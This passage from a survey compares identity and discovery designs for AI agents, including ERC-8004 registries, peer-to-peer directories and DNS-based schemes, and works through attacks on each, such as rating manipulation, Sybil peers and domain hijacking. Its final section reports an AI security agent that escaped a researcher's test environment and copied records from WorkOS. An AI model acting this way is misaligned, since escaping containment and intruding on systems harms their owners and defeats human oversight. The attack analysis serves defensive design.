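Ramil and colleagues criticise earlier designs for relying on outside issuers to vouch for an agent's model, but their own fingerprint still partly relies on one. Owners keep their models secret, so a customer can't recompute the hash and has to trust the issuer's signature included in the fingerprint. The link to a human owner has a similar weakness, because it leads to another decentralized identifier (DID). If the owner registered under a pseudonym, the customer learns only that the same unknown person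 controls both DIDs. Somebody would have to check the owner's identity first, which matters because Ramil and colleagues leave compensation beyond any deposit to the courts.

The framework does little to solve Douceur's problem of false identities. The proof covers impersonation of an existing agent, and registration fees are supposed to discourage anyone from creating many new agents. At the price Xu and colleagues calculated, registering Mallory's 200 chair shops would cost $176.

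### How central control returns

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala et al., 2025) proposes giving each agent a decentralized identifier (DID) whose private key the agent or its owner controls. The chair shop should then need no registry to bind its key to its identifier. But Alice's agent still needs to find a shop it has never dealt with, and other agents need to hear quickly if somebody steals the shop's key. The framework adds central services for these two jobs.

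The Agent Name Service handles discovery. Alice's agent asks it for a seller of office chairs, and the service signs and returns an address, a DID and a summary of the seller's credentials. If Mallory controls the service, it can return Mallory's DID, and every signature check will succeed. A credential from an honest company register could still expose the fraud if the agent requires one and checks the company's name. Huang and colleagues include a compromised name service among their threats, but the defence they list, "secure ANS resolution", only restates the goal of preventing the compromise.

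A second service, the Session Authority, handles emergencies. When an agent is found to be untrustworthy, the service marks all of that agent's sessions as terminated in a shared database. Software at every connection point checks the database and cuts the agent off. Huang and colleagues call the authority "logically centralized" and say it can override an agent that controls its own DID. They present this as a deliberate balance between owners' independence and the needs of companies, and suggest that a group of organisations could run the authority together.

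The balance is reasonable, given how much faster a central operator can revoke a stolen key. But controlling its own key no longer guarantees that the chair shop can trade. If an intruder in the Session Authority marked the shop as terminated, the shop could still prove that it owned its identifier, but every agent connected to the system would refuse to deal with it.

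## Do blockchains and peer-to-peer directories remove the central authority?

Blockchains and peer-to-peer directories spread a registry's records over many computers, so no single operator can secretly rewrite the chair shop's entry. But Alice's agent must still trust whoever can change the registry's program and whoever passes on its contents. If Alice is looking for a new supplier, her agent also needs someone to separate real shops from fake ones.

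### How a ledger replaces the operator

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, which keep their copies identical by agreeing on every change. The computers that approve changes, called validators, also run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the ledger. ERC-8004 is a standard for building agent registries from these contracts, and its first registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

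The chair shop would register its sales agent like this:

1. The shop sends a request to the identity registry, signs it with the private key of its blockchain account, and pays a small fee.
2. The validators check the signature and run the contract, which gives the agent the next free number and records the shop's account as its owner.
3. The shop adds a link to a registration file, which contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services.
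4. Alice's agent looks up the number, follows the link and contacts the shop.

The entry also names an account for payments. The contract lets only the owner, or someone the owner has authorised, change the link, so no registry employee can replace it with Mallory's. But the entry is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay with the token. Mallory could therefore buy a well-rated agent's entry and change its link.

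The specification on Ethereum's website describes two more registries. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings, and the validation registry stores the results of independent checks, for instance by someone who repeats the agent's work and stands to lose a deposit. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three networks up to 13 May 2026 and found that the validation registry was still missing in practice. Base is one of those networks, and its documentation, *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, lists only identity and reputation contracts.

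A registration file can list the trust methods an agent supports, such as ratings or independent checks. If it lists none, the specification treats the entry as useful only for discovery, so Alice's agent can find the shop but learns nothing about whether to trust it. Xiong and colleagues found that only 4% of agents on Ethereum and 11% on Base declared a method, compared with 73% on BNB Smart Chain, where most agents use one of a few templates.

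ERC-8004 needs no central authority to admit agents because anyone who pays the fee can register one. Mallory can register an agent called "Chair Shop" too, and nobody is responsible for removing it.

### Who can still change the answer?

Mallory would gain little by corrupting one validator, since the others would reject a change that the shop's account hadn't signed. But a large enough group of validators could block the shop's own changes or reverse recent ones. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) points out that a ledger can also halt or split into competing versions.

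The contract's program may be an easier target. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, a document that accompanies a copy of the code, describes registries whose program an authorised party can replace while the address and records stay the same. The developer kit *erc8004 0.4.0* connects to a contract named IdentityRegistryUpgradeable. Whoever can authorise an upgrade could remove the rule that only owners may change their links, and honest validators would run the new program correctly. The same power would let that party return an entry to the shop after a thief had stolen its key, which nobody could do if the program could not be changed.

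Alice's agent probably won't keep its own copy of the ledger. It will ask a company that does, and that company could give it a false link. Liu (2026) also relied on such a company, Alchemy, to read the records for *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*. But Liu notes that any complete copy gives the same answer for the same point in the ledger's history. Alice's agent could therefore ask two unrelated providers and refuse to pay if they disagreed.

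The registration file is often stored outside the ledger. If the link is an ordinary web address, whoever controls the web server can edit the file without changing the ledger, and the entry doesn't have to include a hash that would reveal the edit. According to the specification, the standard "cryptographically ensures" that the file corresponds to the agent. That seems true only if the entry contains the whole file, or if the link contains the file's hash, as links to the storage network IPFS do. Of the 2,144 links in Liu's data, 1,990 were ordinary web addresses and nine were IPFS links. Practice differs between networks, though, and 81% of the agents on BNB Smart Chain had their file inside the entry.

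### What have people registered?

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026, then fetched the files these records linked to. The three networks had 173,473 agents in total.

| Measurement | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
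| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 agents, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service, and a declaration doesn't prove that the service works. Many entries were near-copies. Across the three networks, the 98,702 agents with a usable description had only 14,530 different texts between them, and the 50 most common texts covered 77% of those agents. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all the agents. Some bulk registration looks legitimate, however. One account on Base registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate accounts, much as a platform would when signing up its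 customers.

The earliest entries were even emptier. Liu's dataset covers the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, which appeared within eight hours. Of these, 7,856 had no link, and only 72 of the remaining 2,144 links led to valid data. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) reports that only 19 of the same 10,000 agents had a description, a service, a rating and a registration on another blockchain.

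OB-David's forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* classed 32,865 of 34,019 agents on Ethereum as inactive "zombies" by 9 June. One reader replied that agents may deal with one another without recording anything on the ledger, which is a fair objection to measures of activity. But an agent whose entry has no link can't be contacted through that entry, however busy it is elsewhere.

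*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, 386,665 agents on 26 networks on 3 August. Its figures for Ethereum and Base are lower than Xiong and colleagues' figures for May because the two studies used different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how fast the registries grew.

### The price of a good reputation

Empty entries waste an agent's time, and false ratings can cost its owner money. One version of the specification requires an agent to authorise each client who may rate it. But the contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied accept ratings from anyone except the agent's owner and operators, so Mallory can rate her own agent by opening another account.

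Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and Mallory wants the average to be *τ*. A single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

is enough. The contract accepts values as large as 10<sup>38</sup>, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero.

Software could ignore ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. Mallory would then need *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) ratings of 100, rounded up, to raise the average to *τ*. If an agent had four ratings that averaged 85, two ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90 and cost about half a cent on Base.

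According to the specification, unfiltered ratings are open to Sybil attacks, and each reader can choose which reviewers to count. To see how many reviewers might be fake, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent each reviewer money, and grouped reviewers with a common source. A common source doesn't prove a common owner, since an exchange or an app can fund many strangers' accounts. In some cases, the reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts never did anything afterwards.

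At least 98.7% of the ratings on each network had no evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence and using a median instead of an average. Both changes would help, but Mallory could still create evidence by sending payments between two of Mallory's own accounts, losing only the fees.

*AgentValve* (2026) instead proposes limiting how much trust honest agents can extend to any connected group of accounts. If honest agents will risk €500 in total on Mallory's group, adding 200 accounts to the group doesn't raise that limit. The method gets around Douceur's result by using existing relationships, so an honest shop that nobody knows yet would probably start with a very low limit.

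None of this affects Alice if she copied the shop's number from an old invoice. If she wants a new supplier, her agent will probably use a service that filters the registry. Helixa, for example, ignores the average on the ledger and calculates its own score for agents on Base. If Alice relies on Helixa, it becomes a central authority for choosing suppliers, but she can switch to another service without any shop having to register again, which is an advantage over a registry whose operator also controls the records.

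### Looking up records across peers

A distributed hash table spreads records over its users' computers, or peers, without requiring all of them to agree on every change. In the widely used Kademlia design, each peer has a long random number and each record has a key in the same range. To measure the distance between two numbers, a program writes them in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, the key 1011 is at distance 0010, or 2, from peer 1001, and at distance 1000, or 8, from peer 0011. The peers nearest to a key store its record.

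Alice's agent first asks the nearest peers it knows. They return either the record or the addresses of nearer peers. The distance roughly halves at each step, so a search among *n* peers takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* steps, or 20 for a million peers.

*The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* uses a Kademlia table as its index, while ordinary servers store the agents' records. Each record's name is the SHA-256 hash of its contents. A search has four steps:

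1. Alice's agent looks up a skill, such as selling furniture, and receives the name of a list of matching records.
2. It fetches that list and one for each of Alice's other requirements, and keeps only the records that appear on all of them.
3. It looks up the name of a record to find a server that stores it.
4. It downloads the record, computes the hash, and rejects the record if the hash doesn't match the name.

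### What the hash check misses

Laws and colleagues object that this directory ignores compromised peers. Its designers do assume that peers are "honest-but-curious", but they also argue that a hash mismatch or a missing signature would expose a malicious entry. They are right about altered records, but most other actions by a dishonest peer would pass the hash check.

| What a dishonest peer does | What Alice's agent notices |
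|---|---|
| Alters the shop's record | The hash doesn't match, so it rejects the record |
| Offers a list that includes Mallory's record | Nothing, unless it requires a signature from a publisher it knows |
| Hides the shop's record | Nothing, unless another peer supplies it |
| Returns an old list | Nothing, unless it has already seen a newer one |
| Hides the list for one of Alice's requirements | Perhaps a missing list, but the search goes on without that requirement |

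The last case comes from a rule meant to keep searches working when data is missing. In the designers' example, a user wants a medical summarising agent that has passed a safety evaluation. If peers withhold the list of agents that passed, the search drops the requirement and can return agents that failed or never took the evaluation. A careful client would check each record again before using it.

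Hiding a record may also take little computation. In many such networks, anyone can get a new peer number by generating a key pair. Suppose Mallory does this in a network with 10,000 honest peers. About one attempt in 10,000 would give her a number closer to the shop's key than any honest peer's. She could set up 20 such peers after roughly 200,000 attempts, which would take a laptop minutes at most. Searches for the shop would then tend to end at her peers, which could deny that the record exists. The directory's designers mention deposits and rate limits as possible future defences against fake announcements.

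Old records are a problem because any edit changes a record's hash, and therefore its name. If the shop moves to a new server after a break-in, it publishes a new record and a new list, but the old ones still pass the hash check. The design lets clients reject a list older than one they have already seen, but this is optional and doesn't help a first-time customer. A blockchain handles updates better, because its validators agree on which change came last.

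### Readable names and Sigstore

The directory's names are secure and decentralised but not memorable. Its skill names are readable, but each describes a kind of work that many agents do rather than a single agent. The design leaves memorable names for individual agents to other systems, so the directory alone does not provide all three properties in Zooko's triangle.

A signature can connect a record to a name people recognise. The directory recommends Sigstore, a system for signing software without long-lived private keys. The shop logs in with its usual company account and receives a short-lived certificate linking a new key to that account. The shop signs the record's hash with this key, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log. Alice's agent checks the certificate, account name, signature and log entry.

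The shop then has no long-term signing key for Mallory to steal. But Alice's agent has to trust the login provider and the authority that issues the certificate. If either wrongly treated Mallory as the shop, Mallory could sign a false record. The log would help the shop discover this if somebody was monitoring it. The objection that Sigstore is partly centralised is therefore correct, and this conflicts somewhat with the designers' aim of "avoiding centralized trust anchors". Signing records this way is still better than leaving them unsigned, and a client can decide which certificate issuers to accept.

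Signatures are also optional. The checking function in the directory's developer kit doesn't require one unless the programmer asks for it.

### Can anyone recalculate a trust decision?

Kroehl would leave the operator in charge and let outsiders check its work. Suppose a group of rival retailers runs a marketplace for agents under rules they have all agreed. Each retailer wants to know that whoever enforces the rules isn't favouring a competitor. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, proposes to publish the evidence, record its hash on several blockchains, and let every participant run the same calculation. The result is positive only if all five of these conditions hold:

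- At least 31 days have passed since the thresholds became public, and no qualified participant has objected.
- There are at least 101 qualified participants.
- They belong to at least four independent groups.
- No participant has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No group has more than 33% of it.

Anyone who runs this calculation on the same data gets the same answer, but that answer still depends on whoever collected the data. To qualify, a participant needs a high enough trust score and must pass a filter for fake identities. Both come from MolTrust's registry, which one organisation runs. If that registry left out an honest retailer or recorded transactions that never took place, everybody would calculate the same wrong result. The hash on the blockchain would prove only that nobody had changed the evidence since its publication.

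The test also seems to measure the wrong thing. Kroehl presents it as a way to check whether a marketplace followed its own admission rules, but the five conditions measure how many independent businesses support the arrangement. All five could hold on the day the marketplace unfairly turned the chair shop away. MolTrust also signs individual decisions on whether an agent's action fits its written permissions, and outsiders can recalculate those decisions. A similar record of each admission decision would be more useful to the shop.

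Mallory might also be able to fake the independent groups. The system treats two participants as one group if the sets of parties that endorse them, *A* and *B*, overlap too much. On the usual Jaccard measure, the overlap is |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, and the limit is 0.8. If two of Mallory's participants have ten endorsers each and share eight of them, their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67, so they count as independent. Other rules make this harder, such as a penalty for endorsements from fewer than three lines of business, but Kroehl acknowledges that nobody has tested the thresholds under attack. A single fake participant that passed the filter could also block a positive result by objecting.

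By June 2026, MolTrust's registry held only dozens of agents. The calculation could run on a test network with 11 participants in three groups, but several parts needed for real use were unfinished. In the first phase, only verifiers who sign a data-processing agreement may see the evidence, so an outsider like Alice could not simply download it and repeat the calculation.

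## Does dividing authority among domains and registrars limit the damage?

Dividing authority limits the damage if each authority can vouch only for its own names. Several recent designs do this by placing agents' records under their owners' domain names, so a break-in at one company doesn't endanger another company's agents. But the organisations that run the domain name system can still redirect many domains at once, and some of the designs add their own root of trust.

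### What each arrangement is worth

Suppose 100 authorities vouch for agents' keys, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. If any of them may vouch for any name, an attacker needs to compromise only one. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The web mostly lets any authority vouch for any name, which is why the break-in at DigiNotar endangered Google's users.

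If each authority may vouch only for its own names, the chance that at least one is compromised is still 63%. But Mallory can then forge keys only for names under a compromised authority. The chair shop is at risk only if its own authority is compromised, and the chance of that is 1%.

Alice's agent could instead require signatures from at least three of five authorities. Mallory can choose three authorities from five in ten ways, and could also capture four or all five. The chance that at least three fall is

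10 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> × 0.99<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.01<sup>4</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. Mallory also needs three authorities to block the shop, because the other two can't reach the threshold alone. Requiring all five signatures would reduce the chance of a forgery to 1 in 10 billion, but any one authority could then shut the shop out by refusing to sign.

Like replicas of a registry, the authorities give this protection only if they fail independently. If all five run the same software, even a 0.1% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker control them all raises the risk from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If one company owns three of them, Mallory needs to corrupt only that company. The same problem arises if three keep their keys with one cloud provider or must obey the same court.

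| Arrangement | What Mallory needs | Yearly chance that Mallory can forge the shop's key |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 100 authorities may vouch for any name | Any one of the 100 | 63% |
| Each of 100 authorities vouches only for its own names | The shop's authority | 1% |
| Three of five authorities must agree | Any three of the five | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree, but all run the same software | Usually one shared flaw | About 0.1% |
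| Three of five must agree, but one company owns three | That company | 1% |

### Who stands above shop.example?

DNS is the largest system that limits each authority to its own names. The root lists the top-level registries, which are the organisations that run top-level domains such as .com. Each registry lists the domains below its own. A registrar sells a domain to a shop and passes the shop's changes to the registry. The shop, or a DNS provider it hires, publishes the domain's records.

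Alice's agent gets the right answer only if the root, the registry, the registrar and the shop's DNS provider all work properly. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 3.9%. The real risks are probably very unequal, since the shop's password at its registrar is much easier to steal than the root's signing key.

DNSSEC, a set of security extensions for DNS, adds signatures to this chain:

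1. Alice's agent stores the root's public key as its trust anchor.
2. The root signs a hash of the .example registry's public key.
3. The .example registry signs a hash of the shop's public key.
4. The shop signs its own records.

If Mallory alters a record on its way to Alice's agent, the DNSSEC signature check fails. DNSSEC can also prove that a record doesn't exist, so Mallory can't simply hide one. Unlike most web certificate authorities, the .example registry can't sign for a name that ends in .com.

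DNSSEC doesn't stop domain hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of the domain itself. Suppose Mallory steals the shop's registrar password, points the domain to new DNS servers, and replaces the hash of the shop's signing key. The registry signs the new hash, just as it would if the shop had changed its DNS provider. Mallory's records then pass every DNSSEC check, and Mallory can also obtain a web certificate for the domain.

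| What Mallory controls | Names at risk | Does DNSSEC stop the forgery? |
|---|---|---|
| The network between Alice's agent and the DNS servers | Names that Alice's agent looks up | Yes, if the owner signs the records and the agent checks them |
| The shop's registrar account | The shop's domains | No |
| The registrar | All its customers' domains | No |
| The .example registry | Every name ending in .example | No |
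| The root's signing key | Potentially every name | No |

### DNSid: a record signed by the owner

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) tries to reduce this dependence on the upper levels. The draft warns that top-level operators and the signers above them could "modify records without the registrant's knowledge or consent", so it has the owner sign each agent's record with a key that no DNS operator holds.

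The chair shop would publish one text record at _dnsid.sales.shop.example. The record names shop.example as the accountable party and points to the shop's record-signing key, the agent's everyday key, a status page and an entry in an append-only log. The shop signs all of this with its record-signing key. Alice's agent can then do the following:

1. It fetches the record, and rejects it if the domain uses DNSSEC and the DNSSEC check fails.
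2. It fetches the record-signing key from the shop's website and verifies the record's signature.
3. It checks the log entry from the agent's registration, which both the shop and the agent must have signed.
4. It confirms on the status page that the agent is still active.
5. It asks the agent to sign a random number, and checks the signature with the agent's everyday key.

As in AgentDID, a thief with the agent's everyday key can't change the agent's record, and the shop can revoke the agent without that key. A thief with the record-signing key can forge a record but can't answer challenges sent to the agent. The draft doesn't yet let the shop recover an identity after losing a key, so the shop would have to create a new one.

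Ihsanullah treats the DNS answer and the web connection as independent channels, but whoever hijacks shop.example controls both. The hijacker can publish a new record and host new keys on a website with a valid certificate, and the top-level registry could do the same. The chance of losing both channels is therefore higher than the 1 in 10,000 that independence would imply if each had a 1% chance of being compromised. The owner's signature protects the record from a much weaker attacker, who can alter DNS answers but can't take over the website.

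The log offers some protection against hijackers. A customer who kept the agent's old log entry would see that the keys no longer match. But a new customer would follow the link in Mallory's record and could find an entry that Mallory had created in another log. The draft also leaves the log's format to later documents, so companies' software can't yet check one another's logs without a separate agreement.

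The log is more useful for settling old disputes. If Alice's chairs collapse after a year and the shop has let its domain expire, DNS shows only the new owner. The log could still show which domain was accountable for the agent and which key was valid on the day of the sale.

The draft recommends DNSSEC but doesn't require it. Ihsanullah says that without it, the link between name and key rests on the web's certificate authorities together with the log, and calls this "reduced assurance". A new customer would then rely again on a system in which many authorities can vouch for any name.

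### DNS-AID and certificate fingerprints

*DNS for AI Discovery* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler use of DNS, called DNS-AID. The shop publishes a record under its own domain with its agent's address, port and protocol. The record can also include the location and hash of a description of what the agent does. Alice's agent must not use a description that doesn't match the hash.

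The shop can use a standard called DANE to publish a fingerprint of its server's certificate or key in its signed DNS records. If Alice's agent insists on a match, Mallory can't use a false certificate from a corrupt authority without also changing those records. This removes the 63% problem and leaves only the organisations above shop.example in the DNS hierarchy to trust.

However, too few sites publish such fingerprints for agents to insist on them everywhere. Mozley and colleagues therefore suggest that agents on the open internet check the fingerprint when there is one and otherwise rely on certificate authorities. Alice could reasonably choose the strict setting for a €3,200 payment to a shop known to publish a fingerprint.

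A valid DNSSEC signature, like other proofs of identity, does not show whether the agent behaves well, as Mozley and colleagues stress. If the shop points its record to a hosting company's server, Alice also depends on that company's security.

DNS-AID helps when Alice knows the shop, or at least its domain. By design, it doesn't cover searches for companies that sell chairs, which would need a separate search service.

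### Keys that work for only one domain

The *Agent Identity URI Scheme* applies the same division to signed statements about what an agent may do. The shop's agent would be named agent://shop.example/sales/chairs, followed by a unique number. The domain in the name is the agent's "trust root" and identifies the organisation that vouches for it. When the shop's agent presents its signed statement, Alice's agent fetches the key from shop.example and rejects any statement that names a different issuer.

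A thief with rival.example's key can't create an agent under shop.example. If someone steals the shop's key, the shop can add it to a public list of revoked keys. But that list is on the same website as the current keys, so someone who hijacked the domain could replace the keys and empty the list.

The scheme also allows cross-certification, in which one trust root vouches for another's key. This makes it easier to deal with strangers but weakens the separation between roots. If Alice's agent accepts the chair shop's key because a furniture trade association signed it, a thief with the association's key could sign a false key for the shop. The thief could do the same for every member the association vouches for, unless Alice's agent also checked each key at the member's own domain.

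Separate trust roots have two practical drawbacks. An agent that moves to a new trust root gets a new name and has to rebuild its reputation. Searches cover one trust root at a time, so an agent must already know which domains to query. This keeps one company's entries out of another's search results but makes unfamiliar sellers hard to find.

### Hardware anchors and the chip makers behind them

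*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) divides authority by role, copying the domain name industry. A governance authority sets the rules and accredits the other organisations. Registry operators keep the databases, and competing registrars enrol agents and issue their login tokens.

The design also ties identities to physical devices. Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that software can't copy, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine. A registrar checks this certificate, and the registry operator makes sure that each chip backs only one identity. This addresses Douceur's problem of false identities, because Mallory would need 200 devices to pose as 200 chair shops, which would cost €6,000 at €30 per USB security key.

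Some agents don't get this protection. The lowest of the five trust tiers in Drake's design requires no hardware. Cloud computers often have simulated chips, which the cloud provider can create in any number. Alice's agent could accept only the stronger tiers, but it would then reject many honest agents.

Chip manufacturers become trusted authorities too. The governance authority keeps a list of manufacturers whose certificates registrars accept, and any manufacturer on the list can vouch for any number of chips. An attacker who stole one manufacturer's signing key could certify chips that don't exist. If 20 manufacturers each had an independent 1% risk of having their key stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18%. The governance authority could remove the affected manufacturer from the list, but that manufacturer's honest customers might then have to enrol again with different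 hardware.

Alice's agent never examines the shop's chip. It receives a token signed by the shop's registrar, so a dishonest registrar could sign one that ties the shop's identity to Mallory's key. The registry operator has a wider reach, since it publishes the list that other software uses to find registrars' signing keys. Drake's discussion of a compromised registry deals mainly with leaked data. Drake requires operators to encrypt the chips' fingerprints and to make daily backups so that a new operator can take over. False entries in the list of registrars' keys would be more serious because they could affect every agent in that registry.

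The May draft reserves a shared worldwide registry, but it can't open without a governance authority, which the draft doesn't create. Until then, each participating company runs its own registry under its own domain and is its only registrar, so the three roles don't yet check one another. Dividing authority by domain still limits the damage, because a corrupt operator can forge identities only under its own domain. But the operator could secretly issue several identities for one chip, and detecting this depends largely on comparisons and audits by the missing governance authority.

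### One root above many registries

Two Chinese proposals divide the daily work among many organisations but keep a single root above them. Xu's OpenAgenet design explicitly gives each network, or "trust domain", one Root service. A committee can decide which registrars and search services may operate, and publish its decisions on a blockchain. The Root must then issue each approved service a credential.

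A registrar needs approval from both the committee and the Root. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, Mallory could get a rogue registrar approved in only about one in 10,000 cases. The design also limits the damage from many failures below the Root. A registrar can't give final approval to an agent, and if a distribution server alters a record, that record will fail a hash check.

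But the Root's signature decides which version of an agent's record counts as current. With a stolen Root key, Mallory could sign a record that lists a new key for the chair shop, and search services would accept it as a normal update. Xu acknowledges that the committee doesn't make the use of a stolen Root key "cryptographically distinguishable from legitimate trust-domain action". Separate networks with their own Roots could limit the damage to one network, but the November 2026 monograph *OpenAgenet* lists coordination between Roots as an area for further work.

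*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-layer design from the organisation that runs China's .cn domain. An Agent Root keeps a list of approved registries. Each registry enrols agents under its own domain ending, and resolvers copy the registries' records and answer searches. In the paper's example, an agent from abc.com registers under atiagent.cn and becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn.

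A corrupt registry can therefore forge only names with its own ending. But the chair shop has less control than under DNSid, because the registry publishes the records for the combined name. The shop proves it owns shop.example when it registers, but the registry could later change those records without touching the shop's domain.

Even at the most basic level of checking, Alice's agent verifies two certificates, one from a public authority and one from a private one. These are not fully independent, since a corrupt registry controls the DNS records that a public authority normally checks before issuing a certificate. Higher levels add a transparency log, DANE and DNSSEC. The log could expose a change the shop didn't request, but DNSSEC couldn't, because the registry would sign the false record itself.

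Zhang and colleagues built a prototype, with each component on its own server, and measured its speed:

| Operation | Average time | 99% finished within | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent | 58 ms | 153 ms | Over 19,000 |
| Finding an agent | 25 ms | 165 ms | Over 29,000 |

These results suggest that dividing authority by name needn't slow a system down. Unlike Byzantine replicas, the registries don't have to agree on every change, and resolvers answer from their own copies. Registration would probably take longer in practice, since a new customer has to publish a DNS record to prove ownership. The tests involved no attacks, so they don't show how quickly the system would contain a corrupt registry.

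The Agent Root would tell resolvers to stop accepting a corrupt registry. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss what happens if the Agent Root itself is compromised. Whoever controlled it could approve Mallory's registry, or remove an honest one, which would make all its agents disappear from searches.

### Who should govern agent names, and who profits?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a US policy organisation, wants agents to use DNS. Its case follows a discussion among 25 senior figures from cloud companies, domain registrars, governments and standards bodies at a 2026 security conference. It warns that whoever controls a directory decides which agents others can find, so a few technology platforms could shut out competitors and countries could become dependent on foreign registries. It argues that DNS already works everywhere and would let companies publish their own agents "without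 any single platform, registry, or government controlling the directory".

That is a fair description of who writes the records, but it overstates how independent the names are, because a top-level registry can suspend a domain and a court can order it to do so. The better argument is that businesses already depend on DNS for their websites and email, so using it for agents adds no new authority at the top. Ihsanullah similarly argues that a separate naming system would need a new root of trust.

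Supporters of new registries reply that DNS lacks important features. Drake argues that existing identity systems assume a human or a company behind every account, and that they do little to stop someone from creating false agents in bulk. Zhang and colleagues want a root that can approve registries and expel bad ones. These are advantages, but the power to approve and expel registries would also let the root exclude an honest one, which is the danger that the Center describes.

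The companies behind these proposals also have money at stake. CircleID made this point in November 2026 with an article headed "Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It". The 2026 Agent Name Service came from GoDaddy, a domain registrar, and DNSid came from Identity Digital, which runs top-level domains. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Osterweil, 2026), a draft from Verisign, which runs .com, proposes two new types of DNS record for agents. *DNS-Anchored Identity Discovery for Autonomous Agents* (Noss and Jeftovic, 2026) would put agents' public keys directly into DNS text records. Jeftovic's company, easyDNS, sells domains.

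Ihsanullah says DNSid separates agents most strongly when each has its own domain. That design could also earn the domain industry more, because a company with 40 agents would pay for 40 domains instead of creating 40 free names under its existing one. Separate domains provide some protection, because a hijacker who takes one doesn't automatically get the rest. But if the company manages all 40 through one registrar account, a single stolen password would give an attacker access to them all.

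Drake's registrars would also earn such income by selling memorable names, which Drake expects scarcity to make valuable, as it has with .com. Renewal fees would fund the shared registry. To discourage speculation, the draft requires a disputed name to disappear permanently instead of passing to the winner. Drake's own company, 1id.com, already runs a registry under its domain, and the draft would let companies like it compete to operate the shared one.

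DNSid is narrower than the Agent Name Service because it covers only who is responsible for an agent, not how to find one. Identity Digital spun the project off as a company called Known in September 2026 and remains an investor, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*. Known's advisers include Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and a former head of the US communications regulator. But the specification is still one person's draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted it as a standard.

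A recent break-in shows why responsibility matters. On 30 October 2026, an intruder copied records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. According to CircleID, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS couldn't identify the agent's owner until the researcher read a public notice and came forward.

DNSid would have helped only if WorkOS had refused every agent without a valid record and the intruder hadn't found a way around that check. Ihsanullah makes participation voluntary and says a missing record doesn't prove an agent has no responsible owner. Many legitimate agents will lack records at first, so refusing them all would be impractical for most companies.
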